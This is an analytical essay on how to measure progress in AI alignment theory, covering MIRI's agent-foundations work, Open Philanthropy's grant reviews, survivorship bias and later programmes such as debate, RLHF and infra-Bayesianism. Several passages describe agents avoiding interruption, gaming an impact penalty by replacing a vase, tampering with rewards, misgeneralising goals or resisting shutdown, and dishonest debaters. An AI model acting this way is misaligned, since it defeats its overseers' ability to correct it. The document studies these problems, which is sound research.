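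Demski planned to carry on with agent foundations, and people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to. He mainly studies the "tiling" of agents, or when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve properties such as safety. This is difficult because the successor may be smarter than its maker. The maker then can't predict the successor's decisions in detail and has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. Demski hoped the same mathematics would help establish when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

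Demski also disagreed with MIRI about secrecy. In his experience, private research went considerably slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. Soares had expected the opposite in 2018. If Demski is right, secrecy may have contributed to the failure of the 2017 programme, which would make that failure weaker evidence against inventing.

By 2025 Demski had funding. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes a project that spring with four trainees, two of whom became co-authors of his paper on trust between agents. Other people in the field also found money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists these recommended grants:

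- $593,000 for a research programme run by Sam Eisenstat, whom MIRI had hired in 2017
- $244,000, in two grants, for the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which trains people to work on the theory
- $140,000 for Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Kosoy works.

Together they come to $977,000, or about 3% of the $34.33 million recommended in that round. MIRI was to receive half of Eisenstat's grant on his programme's behalf, so it still had some connection to this kind of research. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were two of the six evaluators on the track that recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's total. The published figures are for the track as a whole, so they don't show what either of them thought of the proposal.

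Kosoy's work now has funding until about the end of 2027. According to ALTER (2026), an Israeli non-profit, some of the money comes through two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Iliad, which organises conferences on alignment theory, scheduled a five-day conference on agent foundations, the third of its kind, for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University. Iliad expected about 35 people to attend.

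At AFFINE's first seminar, in 2026, thirty people spent a month on the theory of aligning superhuman AI. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors. The organisers told participants not to try to produce results. They argue that researchers make reliable progress where a formalism already exists, but that new formalisms arrive far too slowly. They think funders want quick, easily understood results, which pushes newcomers towards problems they can state in the language of another science.

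Participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, which shows that they enjoyed it. Its purpose was to make people think more freely, and the organisers accept that they can't measure whether it did. AFFINE has since sought money for a second seminar in January, a longer fellowship and eventually a permanent hub.

The organisers also say that faster AI progress could help this research as well as shorten the time left for it. They quote Demski as saying that with a recent Claude model he could "just keep going and keep making progress". But they expect AI to help most with problems that someone has already stated precisely, and much less with working out how to state them, which is the purpose of agent foundations.

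## How can progress be measured when the yardsticks disagree?

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, found this kind of research hard to measure before AFFINE's organisers did. When it was deciding in 2016 how much to give MIRI, it struggled to find people qualified to judge the work, which did not belong to any one academic subfield. The review it set up is the best-documented attempt to measure progress in alignment theory.

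### The 2016 review

MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it leaned towards work by newer staff, because a larger grant would have paid for more such staff. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and had asked to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, saw a presentation of it and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100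 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially why it should make AI safer.

According to Open Philanthropy, its internal and external reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper that got the theorem-proving program HOL to reason about a version of itself. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done that. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have been much faster.

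The advisers also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if, within 20 years, developers used deep learning to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave it $500,000 for one year, which was still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI 2016). Much of the case for the grant was unrelated to the five results. For example, Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong, and it was unsure of its own verdict.

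The comparison with a graduate student mostly measures how hard the theorems were to prove. That is a reasonable test for someone working in an established formalism, where the open problems are already written down, but someone inventing a formalism may spend most of their time working out what to prove, and the proof can then be easy.

### MIRI's forecast and its replies

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the outside reviews before they came in, and Soares (2016) published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He gave the four written papers chances of 8%, 10%, 20% and 25% of a "good" verdict, so he expected fewer than one good verdict among the four. He thought "meh" was the most likely response to three of them. His forecasts were about right overall, although the HOL paper, which impressed its reviewer, was one of those he had rated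 least likely to do so.

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would need far more discussion with MIRI than they had time for. If so, lukewarm reviews are very weak evidence. Suppose the chance of a lukewarm review was 90% if MIRI had made no real progress and 80% if it had. After a lukewarm review, a funder who started at even odds would put the chance of real progress at 47%. An enthusiastic review would be stronger evidence, because it would be twice as likely if MIRI had made progress (20% against 10%), and would raise the same funder's estimate to 67%.

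This defence is hard to check from outside, because a group whose results take months of conversation to appreciate looks much like a group without good results. Dewey had had many of those conversations and still wasn't convinced. In 2017 he put rough probabilities on his doubts.

Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed with a reviewer who called the significance of one paper largely subjective and was not very impressed by it. But he thought two of the papers mattered as a pair. One showed how to respect logical relationships between claims, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn patterns, such as that a distant digit of π is as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The simplest methods for doing these two things conflicted, and attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction. The outside reviewers assessed each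 paper separately and had not seen the result that combined them.

Yudkowsky objected to judging such work by technical difficulty. In an email that MIRI shared before the reviews, he predicted that any technique people could use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, and that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that". He saw difficult proofs as a sign that researchers were still flailing in a confusing subject. He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for other people to see that they were open.

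Soares guessed that the real disagreement was that he expected aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons to be harder than the advisers did, and that he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. Reading the papers more carefully could not have settled either point.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

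The advisers remained unconvinced, and Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of their opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research. But it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted the passage about the new reviewer at length. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, this time setting the amount by combining a committee's judgements.

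This response makes sense for a funder seeking a small chance of a very large benefit, who should consider the most favourable informed opinion as well as the average one. But one enthusiast is a poor measure of progress, because the more people the funder asks, the more likely it is that at least one will be enthusiastic. If ten qualified researchers each independently had a 10% chance of loving a paper of no lasting value, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them loved it.

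The outside reviewers in 2016 never reviewed logical induction, so the two verdicts don't directly contradict each other. MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that it considered this result more impressive than its older work, and the new reviewer evidently thought highly of it. Part of the change may therefore be due to a better paper.

The experts agreed fairly well on how difficult the 2016 papers were but disagreed more about whether the research would matter. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, so he may already have been more sympathetic to its way of thinking. The people who know a small field best are often the ones who already believe in it, so expert agreement is hard to interpret, whether it is favorable or unfavorable.

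### Six yardsticks

Reviews are one way to judge a programme. Most arguments about progress in alignment theory also appeal to at least one of these yardsticks:

- acceptance at mainstream venues, meaning journals and conferences outside the alignment community
- citations in later papers
- stated problems solved, where someone wrote down the problem before the solution existed
- use in real systems
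- concepts taken up by people outside the programme
- predictions borne out by experiments or events.

| Yardstick | Causal incentive analysis | Assistance games | Logical induction | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream venues | 16 of 18 papers on the group's list, leaving out superseded ones | Main early papers at NeurIPS 2016 and IJCAI 2017 | Short version in conference proceedings, 2017; full paper a preprint | Causal incentive analysis |
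| Citations | 50 for an article on reward tampering | – | – | No ranking |
| Stated problems solved | Tests for four incentives, proved sound and complete | A game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> goals, for one fixed model of a human | Versions of 12 of 17 requirements collected from earlier writers | Logical induction |
| Use in real systems | A definition of deception, reworded by Apollo Research | An assistant that people tried in a Minecraft study | None | Assistance games |
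| Concepts taken up | Models of computing systems in economics | Work by causal analysts and by MIRI's researchers | Bounded rationality; training models for consistency | Assistance games |
| Predictions borne out | World models recovered from small trained agents | Better help than an imitation-trained assistant in one study | MIRI's hoped-for change of paradigm has not happened | Causal incentive analysis |

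Each programme ranks first on at least one yardstick. Logical induction ranks last on venues and use, but first on stated problems, because other people set most of the requirements it meets. Several placings are close. For example, assistance games lead on use in real systems, but that placing is based on a research prototype, and someone who gave more credit to Apollo Research's definition could reverse it.

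### How each yardstick can mislead

Researchers who adapt an existing formalism have an advantage at mainstream venues because reviewers already know the mathematics. The Causal Incentives Working Group began in late 2020 and soon had four papers in major conferences and journals, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where one of the group's founders worked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the first assistance game at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. By contrast, the bibliography DBLP lists the full paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, last revised in December 2020, only as a preprint.

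One of the 2016 reviews shows both sides of this. The paper on learning patterns dealt with forecasts whose outcomes may take a very long time to arrive. A reviewer who knew online learning complained that MIRI had reinvented an existing framework, with unclear notation, and had neglected a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper contained an example built to defeat that method. Roughly, the example is that many forecasts can depend on one coin flip. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads gets credit for all of them, and the method then gives it far too much weight.

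On this point, the reviewer may have been judging the paper by the standards of a problem it was not trying to solve. But the same reviewer also found gaps in the main proof. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications and updated the paper. A group that deliberately picks problems outside established fields, as Soares said MIRI did, will have trouble publishing even when its work is good, and will also get less of the kind of review that found these gaps.

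Citation counts are hard to compare because databases cover different publications. Scopus, a database of academic publications, records 50 citations for *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, in which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to study when a learning agent would interfere with its own reward process. A fair ranking would need counts from one database on one date. Even then, the counts would measure attention, some of it critical. Papers that narrow the off-switch theorem, for example, also cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which makes the original paper look more successful.

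Counting solved problems measures progress only if the problems were worth solving. Causal analysts posed most of the problems they solved. Logical induction has a better claim to independence, but one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, reviewing an earlier MIRI paper with similar guarantees, doubted that requirements of this kind had much to do with safety. The adviser pointed out that a system could miss some patterns and still be perfectly safe if it was suitably uncertain. A system that met the paper's requirement could be sure of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake given more computation.

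The adviser wanted more research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its options are and has improved performance in practice. Soares thought this work was worthwhile, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. The two could agree about the mathematics and still favor different research, because Soares was asking where an extra researcher would make the most difference, while the adviser was asking which results were most useful.

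Practical use is an attractive yardstick because it's hard to fake, but it is unfair to work that was never meant for practice, such as logical induction. Soares told the reviewers that MIRI was starting from ideal methods that no computer could run, so even an absurdly slow algorithm counted as progress. Widespread use also doesn't prove that a theory contributed anything. Emmons and colleagues could describe RLHF as a way of solving assistance games, but its developers didn't need that theory to build it.

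MIRI did best in 2016 when judged by how far its concepts had spread. Open Philanthropy credited it with an important role in publicising and sharpening the value alignment problem, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for this. So the people who found its theorems unimpressive also thought it had helped to define the field.

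However, concepts can spread without the theory behind them. Apollo Research adopted a definition of deception but left out the causal game. Concepts can also spread mostly among people close to those who developed them. The clearest academic successor to logical induction is *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld et al., 2023), which appeared in the same proceedings series as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Oesterheld worked at Carnegie Mellon University, so this is real uptake outside MIRI, but one of his two co-authors was Demski, who was still at MIRI.

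Successful predictions would be the most convincing evidence, but there are very few. Everitt and colleagues wanted their framework to help predict how trained systems behave, but a theorem predicts a real system's behaviour only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions. The 2025 test of world models, though small, is encouraging because the method still worked when the agents broke an assumption.

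MIRI took a bigger risk by counting on basic research to change which kind of AI came first, and so far it has not. This is little evidence about Soares's other point, that of how hard alignment would be. The advisers thought the agenda was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by about 2036. That outcome now looks much more likely than it did in 2016, but it would not show that they were right about the agenda.

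### What a reader can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests why these arguments are so hard to finish. In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, he asks how anyone would tell whether the systems' work was good. Research is easiest to evaluate when it aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Judgements in ordinary science are fuzzier, but researchers can test ideas by experiment or check them with formal methods such as mathematical proof. Carlsmith thinks people have evaluated this sort of work fairly well in the past.

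He contrasts it with conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People think and argue about the question but never get to look up the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last a very long time. He also includes some alignment research, such as theories of agency and attempts to formalise important concepts.

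Alignment theory falls on both sides of this line. Once someone has written down definitions, anyone with the training can check whether a theorem follows from them. But whether the definitions describe anything that matters about real AI systems is a conceptual question. In 2016 a reviewer found gaps in a proof, and MIRI responded with clarifications that others could check. When another reviewer said the significance of a result was a matter for debate, Soares agreed.

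Definitions can be tested to some extent by looking for cases in which they give a plainly wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues did this when they showed that one influence diagram could describe both a safe recommender and an unsafe one. Carey did something similar with a sign error in an assistance game. Such cases can show that a definition or a theorem's assumptions leave something out, but a definition that passes these tests may still not suit machines that nobody has built.

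Adapting a formalism will tend to look better than inventing one on any yardstick that relies on outside experts, even if the two strategies are equally good at finding what matters. An adapted formalism comes with definitions that another field has already found useful, which is some evidence that they are good definitions, though not that they capture the alignment problem. Researchers who invent a formalism have to argue for its definitions from scratch, and most of that argument is conceptual.

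Carlsmith also notes that conceptual research can become testable later. As AI systems improved, for example, researchers became able to run experiments on what had been purely theoretical ideas about deceptive systems. Similarly, nobody could test a large assistance game on people until Laidlaw and colleagues did so in 2025.

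## Which programmes are missing from the comparison?

All six yardsticks compare programmes that people still discuss and leave out the ones that disappeared. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a strategy only by the cases that remain visible. Investors make this error when they average the returns of funds that are open today, because the funds that did worst have mostly closed.

This bias matters here because failed attempts to use borrowed tools probably leave less trace than failed attempts to invent new ones. MIRI had a name, donors and a published plan, so it had to tell people when the plan changed, and they have argued about it ever since. A doctoral student or company team that tries a borrowed tool without success usually moves on to another topic. Only a few report the failure. In 2017, for example, William Saunders and colleagues at Oxford tested a way to block a game-playing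 agent's catastrophic moves, and concluded that it would take too much human labour in harder environments. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers about 70 research agendas, but its "graveyard" for research known to be inactive has only two entries, neither from alignment theory.

### How equal strategies can look unequal

Suppose researchers start 20 programmes by adapting a formalism and 5 by inventing one, each with a 20% chance of success. On average, 4 of the first group and 1 of the second succeed. Suppose also that an observer hears about every success but only one failure, the famous one at MIRI.

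| | Adapted | Invented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmes started | 20 | 5 |
| Successes | 4 | 1 |
| True success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Failures the observer hears of | 0 | 1 |
| What the observer sees | 4 successes in 4 | 1 success in 2 |

The observer concludes that adapting works twice as often as inventing, although the true rates are equal. The whole difference comes from 19 failures that the observer never heard of, 16 of them adapted programmes.

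A complete record would remove this bias, but five invented programmes would still be a very small sample. If each one's true chance of success were 40%, twice that of the adapted programmes, at most one of the five would succeed 34% of the time.

### A list from 2016 to 2018

A fairer sample starts with a list of programmes written before their results were known. Several documents from 2016 to 2018 can supply one. MIRI's agent-foundations agenda was still current, and MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning, listed eight problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed five. Annual literature reviews for donors covered many of the papers that followed.

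The 2025 review is a reasonable place to check what became of these programmes. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and has about 800 links, but its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. One organisation complained that three papers listed under its name had made-up titles. The links led to real work, and the list now has the right titles. More importantly for this comparison, Arb Research admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. This focus probably favours borrowed formalisms. The compilers also change the headings each year, so a programme can lose its heading even if work on it continues.

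| Programme | What it builds on | Strategy | State in the 2025 review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe interruptibility | Reinforcement learning | Adapted | Shutdown is still a topic, but with other tools |
| Quantilizers | Expected utility and random sampling | Adapted | The aim has an entry, which lists other methods |
| Impact measures | Reinforcement learning | Adapted | No entry under goal robustness |
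| Debate | Interactive proofs | Adapted | Has its own entry and new protocols |
| Preference learning | Statistics of paired comparisons | Adapted | Became RLHF, now part of ordinary training |
| Learned optimisation and inner alignment | New concepts | Invented | No single entry, but the problem appears throughout |
| Finite factored sets | A new account of causality | Invented | Continues as factored space models |
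| Infra-Bayesianism | A new theory of learning | Invented | Main subject of an entry with three staff |

The invented programmes in the table all got their present names after 2018, though their problems are older. The 2018 blog version of *Embedded Agency* described the problem behind inner alignment and the difficulty of modelling a world at several levels of detail, and Kosoy set out the agenda behind infra-Bayesianism the same year. But anyone who picks these three today already knows that they lasted, which reintroduces some of the survivorship bias, this time in favour of inventing.

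### What became of the borrowed tools

Safe interruptibility means being able to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford gave the example of a robot that earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, its owner has to switch it off and carry it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, eventually avoids this bias because it values each action as if the best actions will follow, regardless of what actually happened next. Their result doesn't cover an agent that foresees being switched off and plans around it. By 2025, research had shifted to that harder problem. The review's entries on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, include new formal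 proposals for agents that allow shutdown. Elsewhere, the review lists experiments on whether language models resist shutdown.

Jessica Taylor at MIRI proposed quantilizers. An agent that always picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick plans that score well only because the scoring is wrong. A quantilizer instead starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might choose, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of them. Any given plan is then at most 1/*q* times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole range. If one ordinary plan in a million would be disastrous and *q* is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000.

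MIRI called this aim mild optimisation, and it still has an entry in the 2025 review. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on it, but lists only four papers and posts. Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote three of them, mostly about agents that should keep several quantities within a healthy range instead of maximising one. The fourth describes DeepMind's method for training an agent to look only one step ahead while its overseer judges the long-term consequences. Neither approach uses a quantilizer.

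Impact measures penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, and the hard part is choosing what to compare the world with. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with how it would have been had the agent done nothing, the vase is expected to break, so the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. It is better to compare the world at each step with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's second agenda both included the problem, and several groups worked on it for years, but none of the five entries on goal robustness in the 2025 review is about impact measures. Arb Research warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher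 is not strong evidence against their relevance, so this shows reduced attention at most. No institute announced that it was giving up on impact measures, so this is still the kind of quiet decline described in the numerical example.

Debate has lasted better. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check directly. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person picks the winner. The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover. These proofs are part of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need.

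A game like chess shows why two debaters can help. Suppose one system claims that White can force a win within 40 moves, and there are 30 options at each move. The full tree has about 10<sup>59</sup> lines of play, far too many for anyone to check. But if a second system plays the other side and always picks the best reply, the judge has to examine only one line. In theory, perfect debaters let a judge with little computing time answer any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took.

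Real debaters aren't perfect, so a dishonest one can hide an error in an argument so large that the honest one can't find it. A 2025 protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving addresses this problem, with guarantees that hold under some further assumptions. The review's entry also lists a study of whether debate helps people judge controversial claims, and a sketch of how a developer could use debate to argue that a system is safe. Debate is therefore an active research programme built on theory borrowed from elsewhere, though it is still some way from routine use.

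### RLHF as a disputed success

Preference learning had by far the largest effect. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function *r* with a model that statisticians had used for paired comparisons since the 1950s:

P(*A* is preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))</sup>).

Under this model, if one clip's reward is one point higher than another's, people prefer it about 73% of the time. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The same approach, applied to answers from language models, became RLHF. RLHF belongs to a family of methods that the 2025 review calls iterative alignment. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on these methods.

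This was less clearly a success for alignment theory. *What just happened?*, a critical history by Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the theory and the engineering diverged almost at once. Around 2018 the theorists were proposing methods, such as debate, for overseeing systems that people could no longer judge directly. The papers that followed mostly applied RLHF to language models, and Ngo thinks that someone who cared only about more capable products would have done much the same. He holds that this work helped make ChatGPT possible and so sped up AI development. His evidence includes an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on example answers.

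Ngo also reports that a researcher who helped develop RLHF holds the opposite view, and thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good sample conversations instead. The experiment is evidence against this, because it suggests that RLHF made people like the answers much more, but it can't show how soon another method would have caught up. Ngo says he isn't confident that faster progress was bad for the world. He has a stake in the question too, because he now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks.

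RLHF is a success if judged by how much it is used, but someone who judges it by whether it solved the problem the theorists set might call it a failure, or a success for a different field.

### What became of the new concepts

Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its developers trained it for. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, named it in 2019. They pointed out that training, which searches for a network that scores well, could produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal might match the developers' goal only during training.

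Lauro Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated part of this. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always stood at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The experiment confirmed that a system can learn the wrong goal while scoring well in training, but it did not show that the agent was running a search of its own.

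Arb Research gives its best guess at which long-standing alignment problems each agenda would help with, and it lists "goals misgeneralize out of distribution" under more than 20 agendas. Inner alignment has spread further as a concept than anything else on the invented side of the table. But it consists mostly of verbal definitions, so a strict reader could exclude it from a comparison of formalisms.

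Finite factored sets are clearly a formalism. Garrabrant published them in 2021 as an alternative to Pearl's causal diagrams. An analyst who draws such a diagram has to choose its variables first. For two coin flips, the obvious variables are the first coin and the second coin, but "the first coin" and "whether the coins match" describe the four possible outcomes just as completely. Garrabrant instead starts from the outcomes and looks for ways to split them into independent factors. From these he can sometimes infer which variables came earlier in time.

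Factored space models, which he and others introduced in 2024, extend the idea to cases where some variables completely determine another, as the motion of a gas's molecules determines its temperature. Causal diagrams handle such cases badly. The 2024 paper generalises the central theorem about d-separation, the rule that causal incentive analysis uses to find useless observations, so this invented formalism could end up improving causal diagrams, which were borrowed.

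The 2025 review puts this work under natural abstractions, the study of how different minds arrive at the same concepts. It also lists a theory of concepts by Eisenstat and a discussion of that theory by Demski. Arb Research also quotes Demski as saying that he and his colleagues had drifted apart over a decade, but that a conversation with Garrabrant had then started to affect his own research. The work continued after MIRI stopped supporting it, but mostly among people who had worked at MIRI.

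Infra-Bayesianism is for an agent whose hypotheses don't include the truth. For example, in a stream of digits, every second digit might be 0 while the others come from a process too complicated to model. An ordinary Bayesian needs hypotheses about the whole stream, and if they are all wrong, the usual guarantees fail. An infra-Bayesian can hold the hypothesis "every second digit is 0" and assume nothing about the others. Formally, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within the set.

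Arb Research estimates that three people work on infra-Bayesianism. *Theory*, a page on the review's website, lists six papers on it for the year, about a tenth of the 65 listed across nine theoretical agendas. The papers include bounds on how much reward an infra-Bayesian agent loses while it learns, but the work has no practical use yet.

Infra-Bayesianism could also be called borrowed, since economists had modelled choice with sets of probabilities and a worst-case rule by 1989. Kosoy and Appel added a theory of learning and sequential action built on that basis.

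### What the wider sample changes

A programme passes a simple test if the 2025 review lists continuing work on its own idea or a direct successor. Debate and preference learning are the only 2 of the 5 adapted programmes in the table that pass, and all 3 invented programmes pass. Among the three main programmes, the two adapted ones pass, since the review lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among DeepMind's safety teams and gives assistance games their own entry. Logical induction, which was invented, has no entry and fails. In total, 4 of the 7 adapted programmes and 3 of the 4 invented ones pass.

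On this count, borrowed programmes no longer look more durable. Inventing isn't ahead either, because hindsight chose its cases. Adding three results from 2016 by people connected with MIRI makes the point:

- "Inductive coherence" was an early attempt at logical uncertainty, and logical induction replaced it within months.
- Kosoy's "optimal polynomial-time estimators" were a rival approach to logical uncertainty, and her agenda is now mainly about infra-Bayesianism.
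- A class of agents that can reason about equally capable agents got a follow-up by Cole Wyeth and colleagues in 2025.

If only the last of these counts as surviving, inventing also scores 4 out of 7.

Other choices can favour either strategy. Calling infra-Bayesianism an adaptation gives 5 out of 8 for adapting and 3 out of 6 for inventing. Removing RLHF, on the grounds that the engineering had moved beyond the theory, gives 3 out of 6 for adapting and leaves inventing at 4 out of 7. Quantilizers could go in either column, because Taylor used standard mathematics to define a new way of choosing actions. MIRI produced them, so the institute behind a programme isn't a reliable proxy for its strategy.

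The difference in scale remains after all this recoding. RLHF changed how companies build AI systems, and no invented programme has had a comparable effect. That is some evidence for adapting, but one success can't establish much. If every programme had a 10% chance of an effect that large, there would still be about a 48% chance that none of seven invented programmes would have one.

### Work that nobody can score

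MIRI's private research after 2017 doesn't fit into either column. Soares announced that it had largely failed, so leaving it out overstates inventing's success rate. But outsiders don't know how many failures to add, because MIRI spoke of several research directions. If they count as one programme, the rate drops from 4 out of 7 to 4 out of 8. If they were five separate ideas that all failed, it drops to 4 out of 12. Outsiders also can't check whether MIRI gave up on something that another group could have finished.

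When a group that works in secret publishes nothing, readers also can't tell whether it found nothing or found something it thinks is dangerous to share. MIRI at least removed some of this uncertainty by reporting its own failure.

Unpublished work at companies leaves a similar gap among the adapted programmes. Arb Research uses only public information and says that this makes its picture inaccurate by an unknown amount. If a laboratory tried quantilizers or an impact measure on a commercial model and dropped the idea after a month without publishing the work, the review could not record it.

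## How long should one wait before judging a theory?

A theory that nobody uses may have failed or may just be young. Logical induction, which ranks last on practical use, is also the youngest of the three formalisms. Whether ten years is long enough to wait depends on how long useful theories usually go unused at first.

### What studies of science have found

Researchers have measured the lag between research and its practical use in several ways. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations to connect 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles. A paper is one step from patents if a patent cites it, two steps if a patent cites a paper that cites it, and so on. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% connected to a later patent, typically in two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents. If each step took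 five years, a patent three steps from a paper would come 15 years after it. The economist James Adams estimated in 1990 that academic science took roughly 20 years to raise productivity in manufacturing.

Some papers wait much longer. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets little attention for years and then suddenly a lot. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the actual count fell below the line:

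*B* = Σ (*ℓ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *c*<sub>*t*</sub>) / max(1, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the height of the line, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper that gains one more citation each year than the year before scores 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then ten in a single year scores 45. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption that took off in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, a basis of modern statistics, also took off in 2002.

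Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, which are papers recognized long after publication. Mathematics was among the fields that produced the most extreme cases. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. If logical induction ever finds a large use, it could easily be in a field its authors did not have in mind.

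These figures are a poor guide to whether any particular theory will be useful. The studies start from papers that somebody eventually cited, so they show how long successes took, not how many theories succeeded. In the data that Ke and colleagues used, yearly citations for nearly 90% of papers had already fallen well below their peak, and most papers peak early. Authors also cite papers as background without using their results, and inventors can't patent a theorem by itself, so patents may miss some uses of mathematics.

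Mathematical theory probably takes longer than average to find a use, but the lag can be short in machine learning, where a new method may need only software. Researchers first trained deep networks on human preferences in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which relied on RLHF, in 2022. Five years and 20 years are therefore both reasonable guesses for how long alignment theory might take, and they lead to quite different conclusions.

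### The programmes did not start level

Comparing the three programmes over the same ten years gives the two that adapted existing formalisms a large head start.

| | Causal incentive analysis | Assistance games | Logical induction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting formalism | Influence diagrams (1984) | Inverse reinforcement learning (first algorithms 2000) | New |
| First alignment version | 2019 | 2016 | 2016 |
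| Age of formalism at that point | 35 years | 16 years | 0 years |
| Age of formalism in 2026 | 42 years | 26 years | 10 years |

Logical induction also built on earlier work, such as the Dutch book arguments of the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody had written algorithms or software for it. The Berkeley group could convert its game into a POMDP and use solvers that others had spent decades improving. Even so, assistance games took nine years to get from the first definition to AssistanceZero, and someone who judged them in 2024 would have missed their most impressive result.

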